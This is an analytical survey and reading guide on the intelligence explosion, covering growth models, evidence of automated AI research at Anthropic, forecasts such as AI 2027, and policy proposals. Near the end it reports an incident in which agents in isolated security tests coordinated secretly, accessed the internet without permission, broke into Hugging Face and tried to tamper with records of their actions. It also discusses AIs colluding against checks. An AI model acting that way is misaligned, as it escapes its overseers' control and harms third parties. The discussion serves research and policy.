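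The formula they chose corresponds to σ = 1, where σ now describes substitution between computing power and labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how AI companies respond when computing power gets cheaper relative to wages. If labour becomes twice as expensive relative to computing power, a company with σ = 2.58 will use six times as much computing power per employee, while a company with σ = 0 won't change the mix.

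They had data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which came to 27 observations of one company in one year. They ran the analysis in two ways:

- With raw computing power as the input, σ was 2.58. Labour can replace computing power quite easily, and an explosion requires only that λ exceed β.
- With the number of frontier-sized experiments as the input, σ was −0.10, which they could not distinguish from zero. Labour is then nearly useless without more experiments, and a software explosion would require ideas to get easier to find.

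If ideas got easier to find, human researchers could have started an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Whether AI could start one therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow in size with the largest training runs.

The two results differ because they measure the price of computing power differently. The price per unit fell each year, but training runs grew faster than the price fell, so an experiment on the scale of the best current model became more expensive, and its cost rose faster than wages. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power. Measured per unit, this suggests that they replaced labor with computing power as it became cheaper. If the price is instead measured per frontier experiment, the same spending suggests that they kept buying computing power despite its rising price because labor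 could not easily replace it.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for research, so they set it at a third of training computing power for every company and year. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a ratio that changed over the years could make the frontier estimate badly wrong.

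Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, which can relax the limit. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments and twice as many AI researchers, both inputs double, and the condition is again λ > β for any σ. Eth and Davidson make a similar argument that training runs and experiments could keep getting faster. The argument fails if an experiment must use a fixed fraction of the chips that the largest training run uses. Better software would then make experiments and training runs more productive, but the company could not run more of them.

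Small experiments can fail to show the value of an important idea, as happened with the transformer. But developers already extrapolate from very small runs, using regularities in how performance improves with scale, and AI might become better at this than people are. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and ask for more data, which seems right.

A bottleneck also might not limit progress right away. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a case that corresponds to σ = 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most about thirtyfold. That rules out a singularity, but it would still fit a year of progress into 12 days. If computing power and labour matter equally at the start, the maximum speed-up falls to fourfold at σ = 0.67 and twofold at σ = 0.5. Whether σ is 0.5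 or 0.83 therefore makes the difference between a modest speed-up and a dramatic explosion, and 27 observations are too few to tell these values apart.

### Software, hardware and income together

A fixed stock of chips is a reasonable assumption for a few months but not for several years. Davidson and colleagues model a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in others. Better software helps design chips, better chips run more software, and the income from both pays for further research.

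Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone can accelerate in combination. Suppose that the pace of software progress rises with the 0.8 power of software quality and the 0.3 power of chip quality, and that the pace of chip progress rises with the 0.3 power of software quality and the 0.8 power of chip quality. If chips are fixed, software has an exponent of 0.8 and its growth rate falls over time. But if both qualities double, the pace of each rises by a factor of 2^1.1, which is more than double, so their growth rates rise. In a larger network of loops, the test for acceleration is whether the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of exponents is greater than 1, and in this example it is 1.1.

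Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. This result depends on full automation of software research and assumes that the measured relationships continue to hold at growth rates far above any in the data.

Cunningham and colleagues calibrate an extended model in which the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops must add up to more than 1. If the software loop's strength is about 0.6, the economic loops, through which income pays for chips and data, would have to contribute more than about 0.4. They expect the economic loops to be slower, because companies have to sell a service, raise money and build data centres before the new computing power can affect research.

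### Ord's theorem

Jones's equation doesn't limit how much research can happen at once. Ho and Whitfill note that with infinitely many researchers, it gives infinite progress immediately. In reality, even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Ord's 2026 paper deals with this waiting by replacing continuous growth with rounds. Let T_n be the generation time of round n, and let ΔA_n be the capability it adds. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if

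- the sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ... is finite, and
- the sum ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + ... is infinite.

Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so no finite number of rounds can make capability infinite. Reaching infinite capability in a finite time therefore requires infinitely many rounds within that time, with gains that have no finite total. If both conditions hold, capability passes every finite level before that time ends.

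A large gain per round can't make up for slow rounds. Suppose that the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. From A = 1, capability goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the next value has more than 600 digits. There is still no singularity, because the total time also grows without limit. Now suppose that the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability rises by less than 15 in the first million rounds, but there is a singularity, because it eventually grows without limit and the total time is finite.

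This changes what an estimate of r above 1 implies. The table uses Chan and colleagues' average values of λ and β, which give p = 1.39 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months in the continuous model. The last column uses the same equation, but the improvements take effect only once every three months.

| Months after full automation | Capability with continuous improvement | With a new system every three months |
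|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 13 | 5.2 |
| 18 | 1,900 | 18 |
| 24 | No value (infinite at 19 months) | 109 |
| 36 | No value | About 330,000 |

With fixed rounds, growth accelerates without end but never reaches a singularity, and the difference after 18 months is a hundredfold. In continuous models with a power law, accelerating growth always leads to a singularity. Ord argues that very fast growth without a singularity is the normal case when improvement comes in rounds.

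Ord doubts that rounds could shrink towards zero, and he compares the loops in AI research to explain why. Engineers may need decades to replace the machines that print chips, and months to improve the initial training of a model. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes it good at research, and the benefits would probably soon run out.

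Ord expects an explosion to have phases. At first, people set the pace and growth is exponential. As AI takes over the research, rounds of AI improvement get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before, until capability approaches some ceiling and levels off. The equations in this literature would fit only the phase in which rounds are shrinking, though a great deal could happen during it. Ord warns that progress could be dangerously fast even without a singularity.

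### Measurements that would decide between the models

Much of the disagreement is about quantities that AI companies could measure. Cunningham and colleagues published a list of data they would like companies to release, and Ho and Whitfill proposed experiments.

| Quantity | What it would settle | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency since 2024 | Whether r is above 1 | Estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year |
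| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers | How fast research effort grows | Rough figures for staff and experiments, none for AI researchers |
| Progress by researchers with different computing budgets | How far labour can replace computing power | 27 observations of four companies |
| Share of research tasks that only people can do | Whether the human share falls fast enough | No direct data |
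| Time from one generation of systems to the next | Whether rounds are shrinking, and towards what limit | Training runs of three months or more |

To test for a compute bottleneck, Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how many useful software improvements they find. If teams with a tenth of the computing power found nearly as many, the optimistic value of σ would look much more plausible. Another experiment would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. This is harder because it requires a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford. They also want to know how much software progress is due to better data, because new data may be harder for an AI to produce than new algorithms.

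Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times. If these fell from six months to three and then stayed there, that would weaken forecasts of a singularity but not of rapid acceleration. Growth rates can't distinguish a singularity from rapid acceleration. For example, growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, but would never lead to a singularity if the pattern continued.

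The choice of measure also matters. One popular measure is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. That length could go to infinity as the share of tasks the system gets right rises to 100%, and the system might still be unable to learn from experience or solve harder problems. Software efficiency is a better measure for the growth equation, but it gives little indication of which new things a system can do.

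Even excellent data would cover only a limited range of capability, while whether the growth equation has a singularity depends on the feedback at every later level. An r above 1 this year is therefore evidence for an explosion, but not proof. The most informative test would be a period when a company's computing power and staff stopped growing. If its software still improved at an increasing percentage rate, rising inputs could not explain the acceleration.

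## Papers on automated AI research and policy since 2024

Economists who want to measure the returns to AI research need data that only a few companies hold. Since 2024, current and former employees of those companies have also written much of the literature on the intelligence explosion. They have published scenarios with dates, figures on how much research their own systems do, and advice to governments.

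### Forecasts with dates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, in June 2024. He argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and he expected that by 2027 or 2028 there would be some form of government project to build superintelligence.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (2024) predicted when AI could do an AI researcher's job by extrapolating trends in computing power and algorithms. The computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, so "effective" computing power was growing about tenfold a year. In four years, growth on that scale had taken OpenAI from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a clever high-school student.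 He expected a similar jump by the end of 2027, resulting in models that could do the researcher's job. Companies could then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers, who might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

People can measure the growth rates, but the claim that more effective computing power will produce a working researcher depends on the comparison with schoolchildren. A bright student who keeps improving usually becomes a competent adult, whereas today's models can excel at one research task and fail at the next. Still, his date remains possible. Chan and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, AI would handle projects of several months by mid-2028, slightly later than he expected.

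*AI 2027* followed in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors wrote it as a month-by-month story about an imaginary company, OpenBrain. They based it on separate forecasts of computing power, AI abilities and takeoff speed, and on war games. The table shows how much faster OpenBrain's algorithms improve with help from AI than without it.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI does | Pace of algorithmic progress |
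|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Helps programmers | 1.5 times |
| End of 2026 | Does the same work better | 2 times |
| January 2027 | Works in teams that each researcher manages | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Codes better than any human | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 times |

The story then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races against a Chinese rival and its AIs exterminate humanity around 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down long enough to build AIs that people can oversee, and a small group ends up with enormous power.

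So far, events have matched the story's timeline. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. The comparison is rough, because METR measured the growth of the models' abilities, while the story's figures cover only progress in algorithms. It also doesn't test the more disputed prediction, that the speedup will jump from 4 times to 50 times in the summer of 2027. Many people who reject an intelligence explosion could have predicted a doubled pace.

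One of the forecasts behind AI 2027 gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, whatever task length the curve starts from. The physicist and blogger titotal objected that the early dates came more from this assumption than from the data. The objection seems right, and the problem is a familiar one, in which the form of an equation produces a finite-time singularity. Kokotajlo himself thought 2028 was a better central guess by the time AI 2027 was published.

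*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, focused on what would follow an intelligence explosion. They argued that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They estimated that the research effort AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grew about 4%. Once the two were comparable, they argued, total effort would grow rapidly even if AI's growth slowed drastically.

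To show what this would do to institutions, they imagined the events of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. At that speed the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days, would be over in 31 hours. The problems they listed include new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorship, a rush to claim resources in space, and the rights of digital minds. They argued that people can't leave all of these to wise future AIs, because some choices come early and are hard to reverse. Their main claim has no firm date, so nothing that happened by December 2026 refutes it. Its weakest step is the one from research effort to new technology, because a new reactor also has to be built and a new drug has to go through trials.

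### What Anthropic measured

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later he and Marina Favaro presented their evidence in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude, the company's model, had written more than 80% of the code that staff merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

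Favaro and Clark warn that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. A reader of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, explained why with the example of an engineer who spends half the time coding, on projects that each need fixed amounts of coding and other work. If coding became instant, the engineer could finish twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that much of the code is code that nobody used to think worth writing, or that code can replace some of the other work. Anthropic gives examples of extra work, such as 800 small fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

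Claude has become very good at carrying out research that someone else has specified. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. It achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

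The evidence that Claude can choose what to research is much weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked models what they would have done at that point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for a model from the previous November. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

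In September the company published Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with the estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August. The method appears in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026):

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, messages and other documents.
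2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out the tasks and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model graded the work on a scale from AL0, with no AI, to AL5, with no people.

Claude "leads" at AL4, where it does most of a task from a broad instruction and people only supervise. In February, less than 1% of the work had been at that level. No work had reached AL5, but more than 90% involved at least collaboration between people and AI.

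The index rose from under 1% to 26%, but it does not measure the speed of research. If Claude already did nearly all of a task in February and needed slightly less steering in August, the task moves from uncounted to counted while staff save very little time. If the 26% took no time and everything else went at the old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The index can also miss real gains, since a model that helped with every task but led none would score zero. Claude also grades itself, although Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators.

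In August an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the actions that Anthropic's agents tried to take. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of these, or one in 2,000.

### Whether progress has sped up

To measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR relied mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

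Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks put the new pace at anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

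This is better evidence than the 26% figure, because it concerns speed and outsiders produced it. Readers still can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Most of the tasks also have clear answers, unlike much research.

Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

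Surveys of staff are a poor substitute for such measurements. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent guessed that they produced four times as much with Claude as without any AI. In a survey by METR (2026), people said AI tripled their speed but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which developers overestimated such gains.

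Even an accurate measure of productivity gains would not easily show how much they speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a roughly 40-fold speed-up of staff and guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. On that reading, the two estimates differ by a factor of eight.

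An intelligence explosion would require the pace of research to keep rising as the models improve. METR has measured only one rise, a doubling. That could be a one-time gain from a useful tool, with research continuing at the new speed afterward. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop another rise in the next year.

### What AI researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five came from other companies and nonprofits. The 14 main questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether companies would release the systems that did so, whether the participants expected an intelligence explosion,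 and what governments should do.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, although 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Anthropic's later results fit that expectation well.

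Opinions split mainly by workplace. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers said they had watched objections to AI fail one after another. An academic said that anyone who raised the subject risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress, and several participants thought that people who already believe in automated research choose to join the companies.

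Participants also disagreed about secrecy. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such systems for themselves, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The paper's abstract gives the number expecting more internal use as 17 of 25, without explaining the difference. Participants were also divided over "red lines", capabilities that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A test precise enough to enforce may miss the danger it is meant to detect. Almost all participants favoured more transparency.

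The sample is too small and too selective for percentages to mean much. Ten participants came through personal contacts or referrals, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts. The interviews also took place before most of the evidence Anthropic has published. One researcher at a leading company named 40-hour tasks as an important milestone, and by June 2026 METR had found that one Claude model could manage tasks of at least 16 hours.

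### A policy paper from companies and universities

Twenty-two people signed *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* in September 2026. They include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The academics include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered deep learning, Andrew Barto, who helped to found reinforcement learning, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. No signatory lists Google DeepMind or Meta as an employer. The signatures show that prominent academics now take seriously a subject that academics ignored when Good wrote about it, though they don't make the argument sounder.

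Chan and colleagues base their claim that one company could run millions of expert researchers on a short calculation. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On an AI research benchmark, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow a factor of ten either way. The calculation assumes that every chip is used to run researchers, leaving none for customers or experiments.

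Chan and colleagues weigh four frictions that could slow AI progress: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, hard-to-automate tasks, and slow processes. They expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the present pace of progress, so models will have to learn more from their own attempts. That works where software can check the answer quickly, as in much AI research, but less well in biology. Slow training runs might matter less if developers kept improving one model after its main training, but nobody knows how much improvement that would allow.

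They mostly consider these frictions one at a time. A feedback loop that could overcome any one of them might still stall when all four act together, so the evidence supports only the conclusion that AI "could" overcome them.

The policy advice in these papers has three aims. The first is to let governments see what is happening inside AI companies, through standard reports on automation, spending and incidents, and perhaps through resident auditors like those at nuclear plants. The second is to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, through measures such as limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, isolated networks for some systems, and international agreements that countries can verify. The third is to prepare society with emergency plans, medical defences, and legal limits on how governments themselves use AI, because there would be no time to create these once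 an explosion had begun.

Visibility is the easiest of the three to justify, since the information would be useful even if no explosion came. Constraint is much harder. The signatories warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one. People would also have to agree on when it is safe to go ahead. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 workshop that tried to list the conditions. The suggestions ranged from fixing weak computer security to ensuring the AI would not fill the universe with space probes. Conitzer, a computer scientist, concluded that the participants were imagining quite different outcomes, and that nobody has a good way to decide between them.

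### Three kinds of dissent

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis argues that the intelligence explosion hypothesis has not been validated in sixty years, and includes two charts to support this claim. One shows AI progress from 2012 to 2025 as a smooth line without acceleration. But El Louadi calculated the line from the growth of computing power, using a known formula for how errors fall as computing power rises, so it would be smooth whether or not AI had begun to speed up its own development.

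Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. This speedup contradicts the claim that progress never accelerated, but it coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason step by step, so it isn't evidence of self-improvement.

In the other chart, annual research spending rises from $52 billion to $250 billion while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, falls from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

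El Louadi's claim about new ideas has held up better. People devised every major change in the design of AI models between 2023 and 2025, and *When AI builds itself* offers no counterexample. Favaro and Clark think this matters less than it seems, because such ideas come years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up and fixing what breaks. El Louadi also argues that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the power that a few companies already have. That may be true of some of it, but Chan and colleagues list the erosion of checks on power as one of the three main dangers of an intelligence explosion.

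In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may matter as much as electricity, but expect its effects to take decades. Developers have to turn better methods into products, and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took about forty years. In medicine and other risky fields, safety requirements slow adoption further.

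Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing about the wider economy, and even Favaro and Clark concede that most people would feel the effects only as fast as such bottlenecks allow. It is less convincing about AI research, because an AI company can adopt a new model the day it is ready, does most of its work on computers, and needs nobody's permission to reorganise. Anthropic changed how it writes code in little more than a year. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about hospitals and factories while progress accelerates inside a few AI companies.

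In March 2026 the journal *Science* published *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, by James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas. They allow that an explosion may come but reject the picture of a single godlike, self-improving mind. In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of thinking together, such as language and institutions. They point out that models trained to reason often work through a problem as if several voices were arguing and checking one another. They expect the next leap to resemble a growing city of people and AI agents, and want to govern it with something like courts and markets, in which agents check other agents.

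This is a plausible account of how AI systems will be organised, but it has little bearing on how fast they will improve, since Solomonoff's explosion already came from a community of researchers. AI systems could also cooperate against the proposed mutual checks. Chan and colleagues describe an incident a few months later in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of security tests to complete in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

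## What a newcomer should read first

Most works on the intelligence explosion respond to earlier ones, so it matters which a newcomer reads first. Five texts are enough to follow the current debate: Section 2 of I. J. Good's 1965 monograph, the philosophy papers by David Chalmers (2010) and David Thorstad (2024), and two papers from 2026, one by Chan and colleagues and one by Toby Ord. A newcomer needs to read only parts of them, between forty and fifty pages in total.

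This list leaves out several famous names. Kurzweil's curves and Yudkowsky's early takeoff scenarios now matter more to the history than to the argument. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is harder to leave out, but in Section 5 of his paper, Thorstad tries to cover every detailed reason the book's chapter on takeoff speed gives for expecting a fast takeoff. Thorstad disagrees with Bostrom, so anyone who finds his summary unfair should read the chapter.

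### The five core texts

Section 2 of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* comes first because almost everyone since has quoted it. It is four pages long, starts on page 33 and needs no mathematics. The sections on the brain and probability are much harder, and a newcomer can skip them. Good's forecast of a machine before 2001 has failed, but his argument does not depend on the date. His famous paragraph is elegant, but he asserts that an explosion would follow without proving it. The missing step is worth looking for, especially since an article on Gizmodo calls the paragraph "a simple and elegant proof". The text is free on organism.earth. The copy listed in Virginia Tech's repository is only three pages long.

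Chalmers comes next because he turns Good's paragraph into premises that a reader can accept or reject one at a time. The article is 59 pages long in the journal, but the argument is in Section 2, on pages 5 to 16 of the free manuscript. Readers need patience with its numbered steps but no mathematics, and a newcomer can skip the formal analysis at the end of Section 3. Section 4 is also worth reading because it covers how the argument might fail. The later parts are about separate questions of values and uploading human minds to computers.

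The forecasts on page 6 of the manuscript are its most dated part. Chalmers lists Good's date of 2000, Yudkowsky's of 2021 (which Yudkowsky had already disowned), and Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts, which both end in 2030. The journal's page numbers are six higher than the manuscript's, so the proportionality thesis, which Thorstad cites as page 21, is on page 15 of the manuscript.

Thorstad is best read straight after Chalmers because he attacks the premise that Chalmers defends least. The paper is 25 pages long and needs little mathematics. It has a set of growth curves and, in Section 5, Bostrom's short equation for the growth of intelligence. A newcomer can read just pages 1633 to 1640, which contain his reasons for doubt and his reply to Chalmers. His complaint on page 1637 about missing measures of performance is now out of date. The article appeared online in May 2024 and in the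 journal's 2025 volume, so citations may give either year.

Someone with ten minutes could instead read Harris's *Summary*. Another *Summary*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to a three-part series about the paper on Thorstad's blog. Both summaries cover the working paper, which made a stronger claim than the published article.

After reading two philosophers, a newcomer will want some evidence, and Chan and colleagues collect most of what was available in September 2026. The main text is about eight pages long and has no equations. Most readers can skip the mathematical supplement on pages 12 and 13, but the notes after it are worth reading because one of them gives the wide ranges around the estimates of the returns to research effort, which appear nowhere else in the paper.

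Chan and colleagues don't cite Thorstad or Chalmers, so readers have to make the comparison themselves. This is easy because Thorstad's sections on bottlenecks and on ideas getting harder to find cover much the same ground as the frictions in the Chan paper. Of the five texts, the Chan paper will become outdated fastest, because its newest figures on automated research are from August 2026 and it came out before METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

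Ord's paper is a few weeks older than the Chan paper, but it should come last because it is the hardest. It is roughly 9,000 words long and uses calculus and infinite series. Readers who don't know either can read the introduction, the note on singularities, the section called "Going Finite" and the conclusions, and miss little except the proofs. The two papers use the symbol r for different quantities.

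An interview by Wiblin (2026), recorded eight weeks before the paper came out, is an easier introduction to Ord's thinking. The paper is about the most explosive possibilities, but in the interview Ord says that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion and that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away.

### Three ways to continue

**History.** The easiest overview is Burden's (2023) chapter in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, which covers the subject from Samuel Butler to the language models of the early 2020s, but it needs a few corrections. Burden credits Good's monograph with the first statement of the intelligence explosion, but the idea is already on the last page of Good's 1959 lecture, which takes two minutes to read. Burden also says von Neumann was the first to use the term "singularity", though the word may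 have been Ulam's. The chapter's claim that language models are generally not much help with practical tasks is no longer true. Vinge's 1993 essay is short and lively, and it shows why the subject became popular outside universities.

**Models and data.** The 2025 report by Eth and Davidson, published by Forethought, is the place to start. It explains in mostly plain language how better software alone might cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu's paper on computing power then tests the most serious doubt about that idea. Davidson and colleagues combine software, hardware and the wider economy in one model, and their paper is hard to follow without some economics. For older models, Ord recommends Sandberg's survey. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a good place to stop. It warns that new data may not settle the dispute, because people with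 different assumptions about how AI research works can take the same data as support for different forecasts.

The opening chapters of Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky are the best introduction to Hanson's objections to a sudden, local takeoff. The first two, both by Hanson, take up only six pages of a very long book. Chalmers's reply to the symposium covers many philosophical objections, though he chose which ones to answer at length. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* explains why even very capable AI might change the economy slowly.

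A newer kind of objection depends on testing the systems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that forecasts of explosive progress depend on what AI agents can do, and presents two case studies of agents attempting open-ended research. Two cases can't settle much, but public evidence is thinnest on open-ended work because most benchmarks set tasks with clear answers.

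| Read for | Author | Year | Type of publication | Difficulty | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Good | 1965 | Chapter in a technical series | Easy (Section 2) | organism.earth |
| Core | Chalmers | 2010 | Journal article | Moderate | Author's website |
| Core | Thorstad | 2024 | Journal article | Moderate | Oxford University's research archive |
| Core | Chan and colleagues | 2026 | Preprint | Easy without the supplement | Preprint server |
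| Core | Ord | 2026 | Research paper | Hard; calculus and series | Forethought's website |
| History | Burden | 2023 | Book chapter | Easy | Open Book Publishers |
| History | Good | 1959 | Printed lecture | Easy (last page) | Scan on Gwern Branwen's website |
| History | Vinge | 1993 | Essay in conference proceedings | Easy | NASA's technical reports server |
| Models and data | Forethought | 2025 | Research report | Moderate; some algebra | Forethought's website |
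| Models and data | Whitfill and Wu | 2025 | Preprint | Hard; economics and statistics | Preprint server |
| Models and data | Davidson and colleagues | 2026 | Working paper | Hard; economics and matrices | National Bureau of Economic Research |
| Objections | Hanson and Yudkowsky | 2013 | Collected blog posts | Easy | Internet Archive |
| Objections | Chalmers | 2012 | Reply in a journal | Moderate | Author's website |
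| Objections | Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | Essay | Easy | Knight First Amendment Institute |
| Objections | Kirgis and colleagues | 2026 | Preprint | Moderate | Preprint server |

### Guides that already exist

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote their 2012 survey, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, partly for newcomers. It reviews the evidence on whether human-level AI is likely this century, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and whether people could control one. It is still a clear statement of what proponents believed at the time. But in 2012 no AI system was doing AI research, so the evidence is mostly analogy and expert opinion. Both authors also worked for the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded and whose staff already took the danger seriously.

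Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, is the best quick guide to the early ideas, with long quotations from hard-to-find texts, though Muehlhauser calls it incomplete. It stops at 1993 and lists only new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, so it omits Solomonoff's 1985 model but includes several novels. It also has little on the 1990s mailing list where, by Muehlhauser's account, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others first discussed many of their later ideas. A reader found posts from 1996 and 1997 online, although Muehlhauser had believed the list's early archive was private.

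The comments under the timeline are worth reading too. One reader doubted that the history was worth Muehlhauser's time. Muehlhauser replied that it could reduce hero worship by showing how many people had contributed. He had also hoped to find a good idea in the old literature that he hadn't seen elsewhere, but admitted that he had not found one.

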